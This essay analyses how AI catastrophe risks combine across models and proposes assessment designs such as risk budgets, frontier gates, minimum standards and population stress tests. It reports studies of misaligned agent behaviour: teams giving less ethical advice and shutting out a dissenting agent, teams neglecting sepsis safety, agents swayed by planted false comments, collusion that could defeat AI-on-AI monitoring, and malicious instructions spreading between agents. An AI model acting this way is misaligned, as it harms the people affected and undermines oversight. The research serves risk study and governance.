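Stopping new releases doesn't remove model weights that are already public, just as stopping a factory's discharge doesn't remove the chemical already in a lake's sediment. The main difference is that a kilogram of chemical never becomes more than a kilogram, while people can make a million copies of a file with almost no effort or expense. Cutting the factory's discharge by 90% would eventually cut the amount in the lake by 90%, but preventing nine out of ten releases of equally capable models might achieve almost nothing, because everyone could copy the tenth.

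The lake's owner can also dredge the sediment or cover it with clean sand, but nobody can find and delete every private copy of a model. However, the chemical poisons fish without anyone choosing to use it, while someone has to choose to misuse an open-weight model for an attack. Governments can still arrest attackers, restrict the materials they need and repair the systems they target.

An invasive species is in some ways a closer match for a released model. Zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes in the 1980s, probably in ships' ballast water, and multiplied until eradicating them was impractical. Later ships carrying the same species made little difference to lakes that already had it, much as a second model with the same dangerous capability adds little risk where people already have the first. However, the mussels took years to spread between lakes, while people around the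 world can download a model the day it is released.

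## When AI systems interact or fail together

Many AI systems run on the same few companies' computers, were trained on similar data, and act on one another's output. Several can therefore fail at once, or together cause harm that none would have caused alone. Copies of a released model can also multiply like zebra mussels, but calculations of that spread leave out these connections because they treat each user as acting alone.

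### Three kinds of joint failure

Suppose each of the ten factories on the lake has a treatment plant that normally keeps its waste harmless. The trout could still die in any of these ways:

- All ten plants run on power from one station. When it fails, untreated waste from every factory reaches the lake. Engineers call the station a single point of failure.
- Each plant has its own power supply, but all ten use the same design of valve, which cracks in a hard frost. This is correlated failure, in which separate systems respond to one trigger in the same way.
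- Every plant works, but one factory discharges a little bleach and another a little ammonia. These react to form chloramines, which are toxic to fish, so the harm comes from the interaction.

A second power line would protect against the station's failure but not against the frost. Ten different valve designs would not prevent the chloramines. Preventing them requires someone to examine the combined effects of the discharges.

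Hacker and colleagues divide the systemic risks of AI into four levels, which roughly match these three kinds of failure.

| Level | Example | Closest kind of joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| One model | A widely used model's biased output affects hiring, lending and content moderation at once | Single point of failure |
| Several models | Financial firms' models, trained on similar data, all sell in a crisis | Correlated failure |
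| Model and platform | A recommendation algorithm rewards engagement and creates echo chambers | Interaction |
| Model and institution | Predictive policing builds past bias into decisions about where to send police | Interaction |

The match is only approximate. Their second level also includes agents that coordinate with one another, which is a form of interaction. At the last two levels, the model interacts mainly with people and institutions, so a single AI system could cause the harm.

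### Why insurers worry about many losses at once

Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the danger that one event will bring claims from many customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. It will pay an average of $10 million a year whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, annual claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 600 years, so reserves of $20 million will almost always be enough. If all the companies depend on one model and always fail together, the insurer will face $1 billion in claims about once a century, and the same reserves will cover only 2% of them.

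A shared cause made a catastrophe less likely for the ten developers, but it makes one more likely when a catastrophe requires many systems to fail at once. If ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing and society can cope with up to four failures at once, the chance of catastrophe is about one in 40 million if the failures are independent and one in 100 if the systems always fail together.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sources of accumulation risk into the same three kinds. Its lead author works for a company that insures AI agents. The single points of failure it lists include three cloud companies that supply roughly 60% of the computing AI agents run on, and three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with about 80% of the market. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the change a week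 later, after many users found the model sycophantic.

Their examples of correlation include a court ruling that makes many AI companies liable at once and a jailbreak (an input that gets past a model's safeguards) that works on every company's models. Such a jailbreak also matters for biological misuse, because an attacker using it would gain nothing from switching models.

Trout and colleagues also give reasons failures might stay contained. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well against an outage but less well against a flaw that both providers' models share. The technology changes so fast that old flaws may disappear before anyone exploits them. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could hit nearly all AI agents, but none has yet caused a major loss.

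For now, insurers protect themselves by excluding some of these losses and capping the rest at tens of millions of dollars. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, and found no publicly advertised product that covers the combined losses of many insured parties when one upstream model fails. Hurricanes also hit many customers at once, but unlike a hurricane, a model failure may have no outside cause or measurable strength, which makes it hard to define what the insurance should pay for.

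The insurers' caution shows that they can't price this risk, not that it is large. They also count losses of hundreds of millions of dollars as "catastrophic", about a thousandth of the figure in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

### A floor under the average error

If many people independently guess the weight of an ox, their errors mostly cancel and the average is close to the truth. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when AI agents make similar errors.

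In their main example, the agents trade an asset. If its price is $100 and its true value is $120, part of each agent's behaviour is a response to the $20 gap, which pushes the price towards the truth. The remainder is a response to other things, such as recent trends or news. It isn't necessarily a mistake, but it doesn't help to close the gap. Let σ² be the variance of this remainder for one agent, ρ the average correlation between any two agents' remainders, and N the number of agents. The variance of the average remainder is

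(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second doesn't depend on N, so it is a floor that extra agents can't lower. With a ρ of 0 there is no floor, and with a ρ of 1 a million agents are no better than one. (The β in the nuclear engineers' model plays a similar role for failures that either happen or don't.)

For the models Ross and colleagues tested, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a ρ just under one half.

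| Agents | Variance if independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Even an unlimited number of these agents would do only about as well as two independent ones.

### A simulated market

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and removed the part that the gap between price and value explained. They then compared what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models.

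Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, whichever of two measures of general capability the researchers used. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that is right, a bank that buys its models from several leading companies may get less protection than it expects.

The evidence for both findings is thin. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are far from independent. Only three pairs seem to have matched models from the same company, too few to rule out an effect. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would make their answers correlate less with any other model's, even if the models shared the same biases.

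The researchers then built a market with one asset, in which AI agents traded alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after another third. The tracking error, which is the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily as AI agents replaced noise traders, whichever of three models the agents used. With only AI agents, it was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, left the largest error because it placed smaller orders in response to gaps between the price and the true value.

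In the last experiment, every agent received eight comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed value of the asset was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower estimate. This time the tracking error rose as AI agents joined, and with only AI agents it was five to seven times as high as in a market of noise traders. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

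The same agents can therefore steady a market or destabilise it, depending on whether the information they share is true. The experiment gives less support to the claim in the paper's title. Each market contained only one AI model, so the experiment couldn't show whether a mixture of models would have been safer, or whether the similarity between capable models caused the damage. The noise traders also had an unfair advantage, since random traders can't fall for false commentary. Human traders would have been a better comparison.

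The simulation is even further from being evidence about catastrophe. Real markets have many linked assets, rules that can limit the damage, and traders who adapt and might profit by betting against a mistaken crowd. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the result holds outside finance. Market losses can also reverse quickly, as in the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. A power grid or a weapons system might not recover the same way, and the simulation doesn't estimate how often agents in charge of one would make the same mistake at the same time.

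### How alike different companies' models are

Correlated errors matter for safety because developers often use one model to check another's work. If both models miss the same problems, the check adds little.

Other evidence suggests that models share blind spots. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. For example, if each program failed 10% of the time, a vote among five would fail about 0.9% of the time with independent errors, but more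 than 5% of the time with less than half that improvement.

A high correlation can be misleading, however. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But two excellent forecasters who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction every time, so their errors will correlate perfectly although neither is biased. Some of the correlation between the models' errors must come from events nobody could have predicted.

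*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models agree on tests partly because some questions are hard for all of them, so how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the questions, the models and the baseline. Counting companies probably overstates how diverse their models are, but it is uncertain by how much.

### How interactions cause harm

AI agents can interact harmfully even if they are not alike. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two oncoming cars try to avoid each other but swerve to the same side of the road. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as when pricing programs that ought to compete keep prices high. Collusion could also help AI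 systems escape human control, because some safety plans rely on one AI to monitor another.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gives an example of conflict. Four agents share an energy reserve, and each has instructions to keep its own electricity running but no instructions to preserve the reserve. As with the factories that share the lake's capacity, the harm comes from the pattern of withdrawals over time rather than from any single withdrawal.

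Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, including networks that spread errors and feedback loops that amplify them. In one small experiment, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered factual questions about the original article using only the latest version. Its score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. It lost about 6% of its remaining correct answers per step, which someone testing a single rewrite might dismiss as minor.

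Feedback loops have already appeared outside the laboratory. In 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. Trout and colleagues describe how the chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out.

Malicious instructions can also spread from agent to agent. Suppose each compromised agent compromises R others on average. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about 1/(1 − R) agents in total, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R exceeds 1, the outbreak can spread through much of the network. An assessor who approved each new connection between agents because it raised R only slightly could miss the connection that raised it above 1, just as the regulator missed the eighth outfall.

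Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop a more detailed model with a threshold of this kind, using illustrative numbers. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They find that dividing a network into separate parts, or using models that don't share the same weaknesses, can stop an outbreak from spreading. Dividing the network doesn't help with a flaw that every agent already has, so for that they recommend limiting how many systems depend on any one model. They also argue that monitoring can't prevent irreversible harm, but this follows from their assumption that a reviewer can't intercept the harmful action in time.

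Agents can also influence one another's opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told each of 50 agents what the others thought and asked it to choose between two positions, A and B. If m is the share of agents who support A minus the share who support B, the chance that an agent chooses A is close to

P = ½[1 + tanh(k(m + h))]

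Here k is the strength of the pull towards the majority, h is the agent's own leaning towards A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

Suppose h is 0.1, so the agents lean slightly towards A, but 95% of them currently support B. If k is 2, each agent has only a 4% chance of choosing A, so the majority for B persists. If k is 1, the chance is 17%, so support for A grows from 5% and the group gradually returns to A.

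De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, a majority opposed to the group's own leaning could persist on more than 60% of the pairs. In one run, 35 agents that never changed position converted a group of 50, which stayed converted after they left. On another topic, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The agents in this experiment only stated opinions and had no memory of earlier rounds, so it doesn't show that a crowd could persuade an agent to do something dangerous.

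### Teams that behave worse than their members

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn organisations not to assume that a team of well-behaved agents will behave well. Two studies from 2026 support this warning.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model on 12 tasks. Ten of the tasks asked for business advice in situations where real companies had broken the law, such as increasing a bank's profits from loans. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals were better for business but less ethical. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams 0.38 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1 and the single agents 0.72. In some teams, an agent raised an ethical concern and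 the others stopped sending it emails.

The difference depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the business advice but not on a task about recommending news articles. The researchers found little or no difference with OpenAI's GPT models.

To look for the cause, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Each team had one manager and eight programmers. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower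 than the share caught by a single agent's, or about 16 more missed cases among the 28 sepsis patients in the test.

The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other recent models and at most about 5 for two less capable ones. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so more capable models don't always make worse teams.

Much of the problem was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the whole program and more likely to ignore a danger or treat it as another agent's job. Asking them to review one another's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

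Training may also help. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model that learned from rewards given to whole groups of agents. In tests of group behaviour, none of the agents joined a cyberattack or took control from humans, and at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But the model is well below the frontier, and its tests offered a clear choice between right and wrong, whereas the sepsis task had no option that met both goals. An agent that cuts corners on a task like that might still refuse to take part in an obvious atrocity.

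### Synergy and antagonism among AI systems

The sepsis teams' failures look synergistic, in ecologists' terms, because the teams did worse than either of two predictions. A simple null model would predict that a team does as well as one agent using the same model. If the agents checked for danger independently, the team should do even better. For example, if nine independent agents each had a 50% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one noticed it would be 99.8%.

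Other combinations look antagonistic. When the trading agents had accurate information, they brought the price closer to the true value as more of them joined, and AI that repairs security flaws can offset some of the harm from AI that exploits them. But Srinivasan and colleagues also cite research showing that models can do more harm together than alone. As with warming and pesticides, the result depends on which systems interact and under what conditions.

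Correlated failure is different from synergy. In the insurance example, the companies averaged ten claims a year whether or not they failed together. Correlation only concentrated the claims in a few years, while synergy would have raised the average. Likewise, ten valves that crack in the same frost release no more waste than ten that crack in different years. But the lake might recover from one spill a year and not from ten at once, so correlation does the most damage when the receptor's capacity is limited.

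Hacker and colleagues treat collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms as one mark of systemic risk. Such excess harm is synergy under the additive null model. Anyone who applied that test to AI would face the ecologists' problem of choosing a null model, with much less data. Nobody seems to have counted synergies among AI systems, and the existing experiments would be a poor basis for a count because researchers often design them to make groups of agents fail.

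## Which assessment design fits each way of accumulating

An assessor who can't yet count the interactions between AI systems still has to choose a way to combine their risks, and that choice can determine whether a set of models is judged acceptable. To use invented numbers, suppose that models A, B, C and D have a 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1% chance, respectively, of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the public will accept a total risk of 0.8% a year.

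| How the risks combine | Total risk in a year | Within the 0.8% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chances add up | About 1.0% | No |
| Only the largest counts | 0.4% | Yes |
| They add up, and each of the six pairs adds 0.05% | About 1.3% | No |

Over ten years, these totals come to about 10%, 4% and 12%. The models are the same in every row, so testing each one more carefully would not show which total is right.

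### A design for each structure

| How risk builds up | Design | What to measure | What triggers an assessment | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chances add up | Total budget with allocated shares | Each model's chance of catastrophe | A new source of risk, or growth in an old one | The shares must fit within the limit |
| Many systems strain one capacity | Total budget with allocated shares | Combined load, and how much the receptor can take | Load approaches capacity | Cut the load or raise the capacity |
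| The most capable model sets the risk | Gate at the frontier | Highest capability so far | A model beats the record | The new model must be within the limit |
| The least safeguarded model sets the risk | Minimum standard, with monitoring of all available models | Help that attackers can get from each model | A model becomes capable enough, or its safeguards change | Every capable model must meet the standard |
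| Capability spreads | Review before irreversible release | Risk over the whole time that copies remain usable | A plan to publish weights | Even a pessimistic estimate must be acceptable |
| Systems interact or fail together | Population tests and stress tests | Harm from the whole group under pressure | New connections, or more reliance on one model | The group must stay within the limit under stress |

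### A budget for risks that add up

If the four risks add up, the regulator has 0.8% to divide among models whose risks would otherwise total 1.0%, much as a state divides a lake's total maximum daily load. It could tell every developer to cut its risk by a fifth, leaving shares of 0.32%, 0.24%, 0.16% and 0.08%. But model A would then keep the largest share because it was the most dangerous at the start. Equal shares of 0.2% would avoid that. A's developer would have to halve its risk and B's would have to cut its risk by a third, while D's could double its risk.

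Only a body with power over every developer can run such a budget, because no company knows how much risk the others are adding. If the developers are in several countries, their governments would need to agree on how to divide it.

Suppose the regulator wrongly assumes that only the largest risk counts. It records a total of 0.4%, approves all four models, and would keep approving any new model with a risk below 0.4%. After ten more models at 0.35% each, it would still record 0.4%, while the actual total would be about 4.4%.

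The opposite mistake is to add the risks together when only the largest counts. A regulator that did this might order B off the market to bring the sum down to 0.7%. B's users would lose their model, but the actual total risk would stay at 0.4%.

### A budget for a shared capacity

The same arithmetic works for loads. Suppose the four models generate 40, 30, 20 and 10 reports of security flaws a week, and software maintainers can deal with 80. The total is 100, so the regulator has to remove 20 reports, which can come from any of the models. It could instead pay for more maintainers, but it has no comparable way to raise the 0.8% limit on catastrophe.

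The load can exceed the capacity even if nobody releases a model, for example if A's users double. An assessor therefore has to watch the maintainers' backlog as well as new releases. A planned US "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" might be able to do this. CGTN (2026) reports that a government order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form it with industry, to identify software vulnerabilities and find ways to fix them. It could count reports from every source, but companies would take part voluntarily.

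A regulator who looked only at the model with the largest load would see no problem, because A's 40 reports take up only half the capacity. It would also be a mistake to treat every report as equally harmful, since the first 80 a week do little damage and the next 20 create a growing backlog.

### A gate at the frontier

When the most capable model determines the risk, the assessor needs to examine closely only models that are more capable than all earlier ones. If A is the most capable of the four, a new model that is less capable than A and has a 0.35% risk would need only a light check, while a more capable one with a 0.9% risk would fail.

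METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI companies, shows what such a gate could look like. In one of its examples, a model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability when it can succeed half the time at challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company runs quick tests each time effective computing power doubles during training and a full assessment before release. It generally repeats the full assessment every six months for its most capable models on the market. METR doesn't present the template as its own view of an ideal policy.

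Leading developers and outside testers can use this design because only a few models need the expensive tests, but the developers have to know the current record. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a guide to complying with the AI Act, suggests that companies analyse the capabilities of other models on the market.

A gate that tests only the most capable model fails if another model is riskier. Suppose D is the most capable of the four but has excellent safeguards, and A is an older model with poor ones. A regulator who tested only D would report a risk of 0.1%, even though attackers could use A.

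### Minimum standards for every capable model

If attackers can choose freely among the four models, they will use A, and the total risk of misuse is 0.4%. Improving A to 0.1% would reduce the total only to 0.3%, because attackers would switch to B. To reduce the total to 0.2%, the regulator needs a standard of 0.2% for every model capable enough to be dangerous. Only A and B would have to improve, because C and D already meet that standard.

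A total budget would misdirect effort here. The developers of C and D could together cut 0.2 percentage points, which would bring the sum to 0.8% and meet the budget, but attackers would still use A.

The standard has to cover old models as well as new ones, since a new jailbreak can defeat safeguards that used to work. A public testing institute can download and test an open-weight model without asking its developer. Enforcement is harder, because no standard can repair copies that people have already downloaded.

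METR's template applies similar reasoning to theft. It doesn't require strong protection for the weights of a model less capable than available open-weight models, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

### Review before weights become public

Suppose D's developer believes that publishing the model's weights would leave its risk at 0.1% a year, but the true figure is 0.5%. If D stays on the developer's computers and the developer withdraws it after six months, the chance of catastrophe is 0.25%. If the weights are public and the danger persists for ten years, the chance is 4.9%.

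The same uncertainty can therefore justify different decisions. If the developer thinks the risk is probably 0.1% a year but could be 0.5%, it might reasonably offer D as a service and watch for trouble. Before publishing the weights, it should ask whether 0.5% a year would be acceptable for as long as people can use copies of the model. Someone outside the company should check the answer, because otherwise the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

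SB 53 gives outsiders little time to do this. Developers can publish the required report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law. A report published on the same day as the weights comes too late to change the decision to release the model. However, large developers must describe how they review their own risk assessments before release.

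The main error here is relying on monitoring after release. Requiring the full review for every update to a hosted model would also be a mistake, because it would delay safety repairs.

### Stress tests for whole populations

Four models form six pairs, and n models form n(n − 1)/2. If each pair adds a risk of 0.05%, interactions add 0.3% with four models and 1.4% with eight, which form 28 pairs. If a regulator ignored interactions and made the original four developers cut their own risks to a total of 0.8%, the actual total for those four models would still be about 1.1%.

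To find that extra 0.3%, an assessor has to run the models together and compare the group's behaviour with a prediction from single-model tests. METR's template lists interactions with other AI systems among the things a company should consider about its own model. But a company has limited access to its rivals' systems, so a public institute or the regulator of a particular industry is better placed to run group tests. If the systems don't interact, the tester will have paid for a difficult experiment that gives the same result as adding up the models' separate risks.

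Bank regulators face a similar problem because a recession hits every bank at once. In a stress test, they give large banks the same hypothetical crisis and estimate what each would lose. AI evaluators might similarly try one new jailbreak on every major model, or feed the same false report to all the agents that help run a power grid, and count how many fail together.

Nagaraj and Lee, whose model of spreading attacks appeared earlier, also adapt two kinds of bank test to AI agents. The bottom-up kind starts from what each agent could do. In simplified notation, an agent's shortfall in a given situation is

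shortfall = aE − bC

Here E is the harm the agent could cause, a is the share of it that the situation makes possible, C is the harm its controls could prevent or reverse, and b is how well they work in that situation. Suppose E is 10 and C is 8. On a calm day, a is 0.5 and b is 1, so the controls can handle 3 units more harm than the agent could cause. In a crisis, a rises to 1 and b falls to 0.5 because human reviewers can't keep up. The controls now fall 6 units short, and if 1,000 similar agents face the same crisis, the total shortfall is 6,000 units.

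The top-down test predicts total harm from a few figures for the whole population, such as how common attacks are, how many agents share a model and how long agents work between human checks. Regulators use each kind of test to check the other. If the results disagree, the top-down figures probably leave something out, such as a hidden connection between agents. Agreement is less informative, since both tests could leave out the same danger.

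Nagaraj and Lee recommend looking at the worst outcomes as well as the average. Suppose a shared flaw has a 1% chance each year of making every agent cause 100 units of harm. The average is 1 unit per agent per year, but the average over the worst 5% of years is 20.

Tests in calm conditions can also mislead if agents copy one another more under pressure. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if each agent takes on a share λ of the others' average harm, the group's average harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 in normal times to 0.5 in a crisis, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 2, even if no two agents use the same model. In an experiment, Hansen and Lee found that AI agents followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human finance professionals. This suggests agents copy less than people do, but nobody has tested whether they copy more in a crisis.

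The comparison with banks does not extend to the remedy. A weak bank can raise more capital to absorb losses, but Nagaraj and Lee see no equivalent for AI agents. They instead propose better controls and less dependence on shared models. For irreversible harm, they replace the shortfall calculation with a firm limit on its probability, because no control can undo such harm. All their figures are illustrative, so the method is more developed than the evidence needed to use it.

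### How to find out which structure applies

One test is to remove a model, recompute the total and see how far it falls.

| Model removed | Fall if the risks add up | Fall if only the largest counts | Fall if pairs also interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 0.55 points |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |

When the risks add up, the falls in total risk from removing each of the four models sum to 1.0, which equals the total. When only the largest risk counts, the falls sum to 0.1, less than the total of 0.4, because the models can replace one another. When the models interact, the falls sum to 1.6, more than the total of 1.3, because removing either model in a pair also removes the risk from their interaction. In that case, removing D lowers the total by two and a half times D's own risk.

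This calculation depends on an assumption about how the risks combine, so it shows only what each assumption would imply. Withdrawals of real models could provide evidence about which assumption is right. If a company takes a popular model offline and attacks fall by about that model's share, the risks are probably separate. If attackers move to another model and the number of attacks stays the same, the best remaining model matters more. A short outage would be a poor test because attackers can wait for it to end.

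An assessor can also divide the sum of the risks by the largest one, which here gives 1.0/0.4, or 2.5. This is the maximum cumulative ratio from toxicology, applied to AI models. If the risks add up, an assessor who looks only at A misses 60% of the total. The ratio shows how much difference adding the risks would make, but not whether they do add up. Whether the choice of rule matters depends on the limit. With a limit of 1.5%, the four models would be acceptable under all three rules, and with a limit of 0.3% they would fail under all three. The regulator has to settle which rule applies only because the rules give different results at the actual limit of 0.8%.

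Correlation can change the result even when every model has its own chance of failing. Suppose 0.1 percentage points of each model's risk come from one shared flaw that would make all four fail. The separate risks are then 0.3%, 0.2%, 0.1% and zero. The shared flaw adds 0.1% only once, so the total is 0.7%. The models now meet the limit, although none of them is safer.

To detect such a flaw, an assessor can estimate how likely B is to fail if A has failed. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.3%. With the shared flaw it is about 25%, because a quarter of A's failures come from a flaw that B also has. Bank regulators have a related measure, CoVaR, which estimates how large the whole system's losses could become when one bank is in distress. For AI, the best available evidence on correlation comes from ordinary errors, such as those of the simulated traders. Catastrophic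 failures may be more or less closely correlated than ordinary errors.

Records of incidents and near misses offer the most direct evidence. A budget makes sense if incidents are spread across many models in proportion to use. A gate is better if they cluster in the most capable models, and a minimum standard is better if they cluster in poorly safeguarded ones. Incidents that involve several systems at once suggest a need for population tests. The assessor has to allow for how much people use each model, since a model with four times as many users would have about four times as many incidents even if it were no more dangerous.

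Investigators would need to know which model was involved, but the public often won't know. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents involving frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but reports about other models are voluntary. The office's public reports, due annually from January 2027, will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The office itself could trace incidents to models, and so could European regulators, since the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says companies must report serious incidents quickly, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

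The tests may give different results for different kinds of catastrophe. Suppose half of each model's risk comes from loss of control, which adds up across models, and half comes from misuse by attackers who choose the most helpful model. If loss of control contributes 0.5% in total and misuse contributes 0.2%, the four models' combined risk of 0.7% is within the limit, but the regulator would still need a budget for loss of control and a minimum standard for misuse.

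### What current rules assess

SB 53 mostly works as a gate for frontier models. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass harm from "a single incident", which probably excludes slow damage to institutions. If the four models were all frontier models, each developer would assess its own, and the law doesn't require anyone to add up the results.

According to AGORA's copy of the law, a developer can disregard the risk from information that the public could get in a similar form elsewhere, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't argue that its model's marginal risk is low because a competitor's chatbot provides similar dangerous information.

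California's legislators recognised that regulating only frontier models may not be enough. They wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but found that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. The EU's rules have a similar gap. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, models trained with between 10^23 operations and the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 have to meet transparency and copyright rules but not the safety rules for systemic risk.

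Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must decide whether the "systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable, so the unit of assessment is again one model. They must also consider information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. The European Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. This makes it harder for a company to split one risky upgrade into several small releases that each look safe. The EU's AI Office sees the safety frameworks of all the companies that sign the code, so it can compare them better than any company can.

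The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, uses the company as its unit of assessment. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the accord's principle that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology safely". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: a company sets up controls, an internal team checks them, an external auditor checks whether they work, and a board committee oversees the results.

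If A, B, C and D came from four of these companies, all four could pass their audits while the total risk was 1.3%. The audits would still be useful, because an estimate of 0.4% for A is unreliable if A's safeguards don't work. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. This could lead to a minimum standard for the six of them, but it would not bind anyone else.

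The accord is voluntary and its audits have barely begun. The companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Are the numbers good enough for a budget?

A critic could accept this arithmetic but object that nobody knows whether a model's yearly risk is 0.4% or 0.04%. If every estimate in the example could be three times too high or too low, the sum could be anything from about 0.3% to 3%, and comparing it with a limit of 0.8% wouldn't tell us much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes quickly.

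Developers would also have a reason to underestimate their risk. A company whose allowed share is 0.2% could choose assumptions that lower its estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%, and an outsider would struggle to prove the estimate wrong, whereas an inspector can measure the phosphorus in a factory's pipe.

Regulators can't yet enforce a budget in tenths of a percentage point, as the critic says, but a gate or a minimum standard also requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies make that decision every time they release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that the policies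 didn't make measurable. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit limit still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders have difficulty examining that limit. An explicit limit also makes it easier to notice when the company weakens its standards.

Rough numbers can be enough when they are far from the limit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% on average, if companies and governments take no additional measures. The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. Even the lower figure is about 3.6% a year, more than four times the 0.8% limit in the example. However, these are judgements, and the interval doesn't account for mistakes the experts might share. The figures are a reason to look for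 ways to reduce the risk, but a poor basis for allocating shares to companies.

Some decisions don't need a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A regulator could similarly require that no single jailbreak or faulty update be able to disable several essential services at once, and testers could look for violations without estimating how often they would occur.

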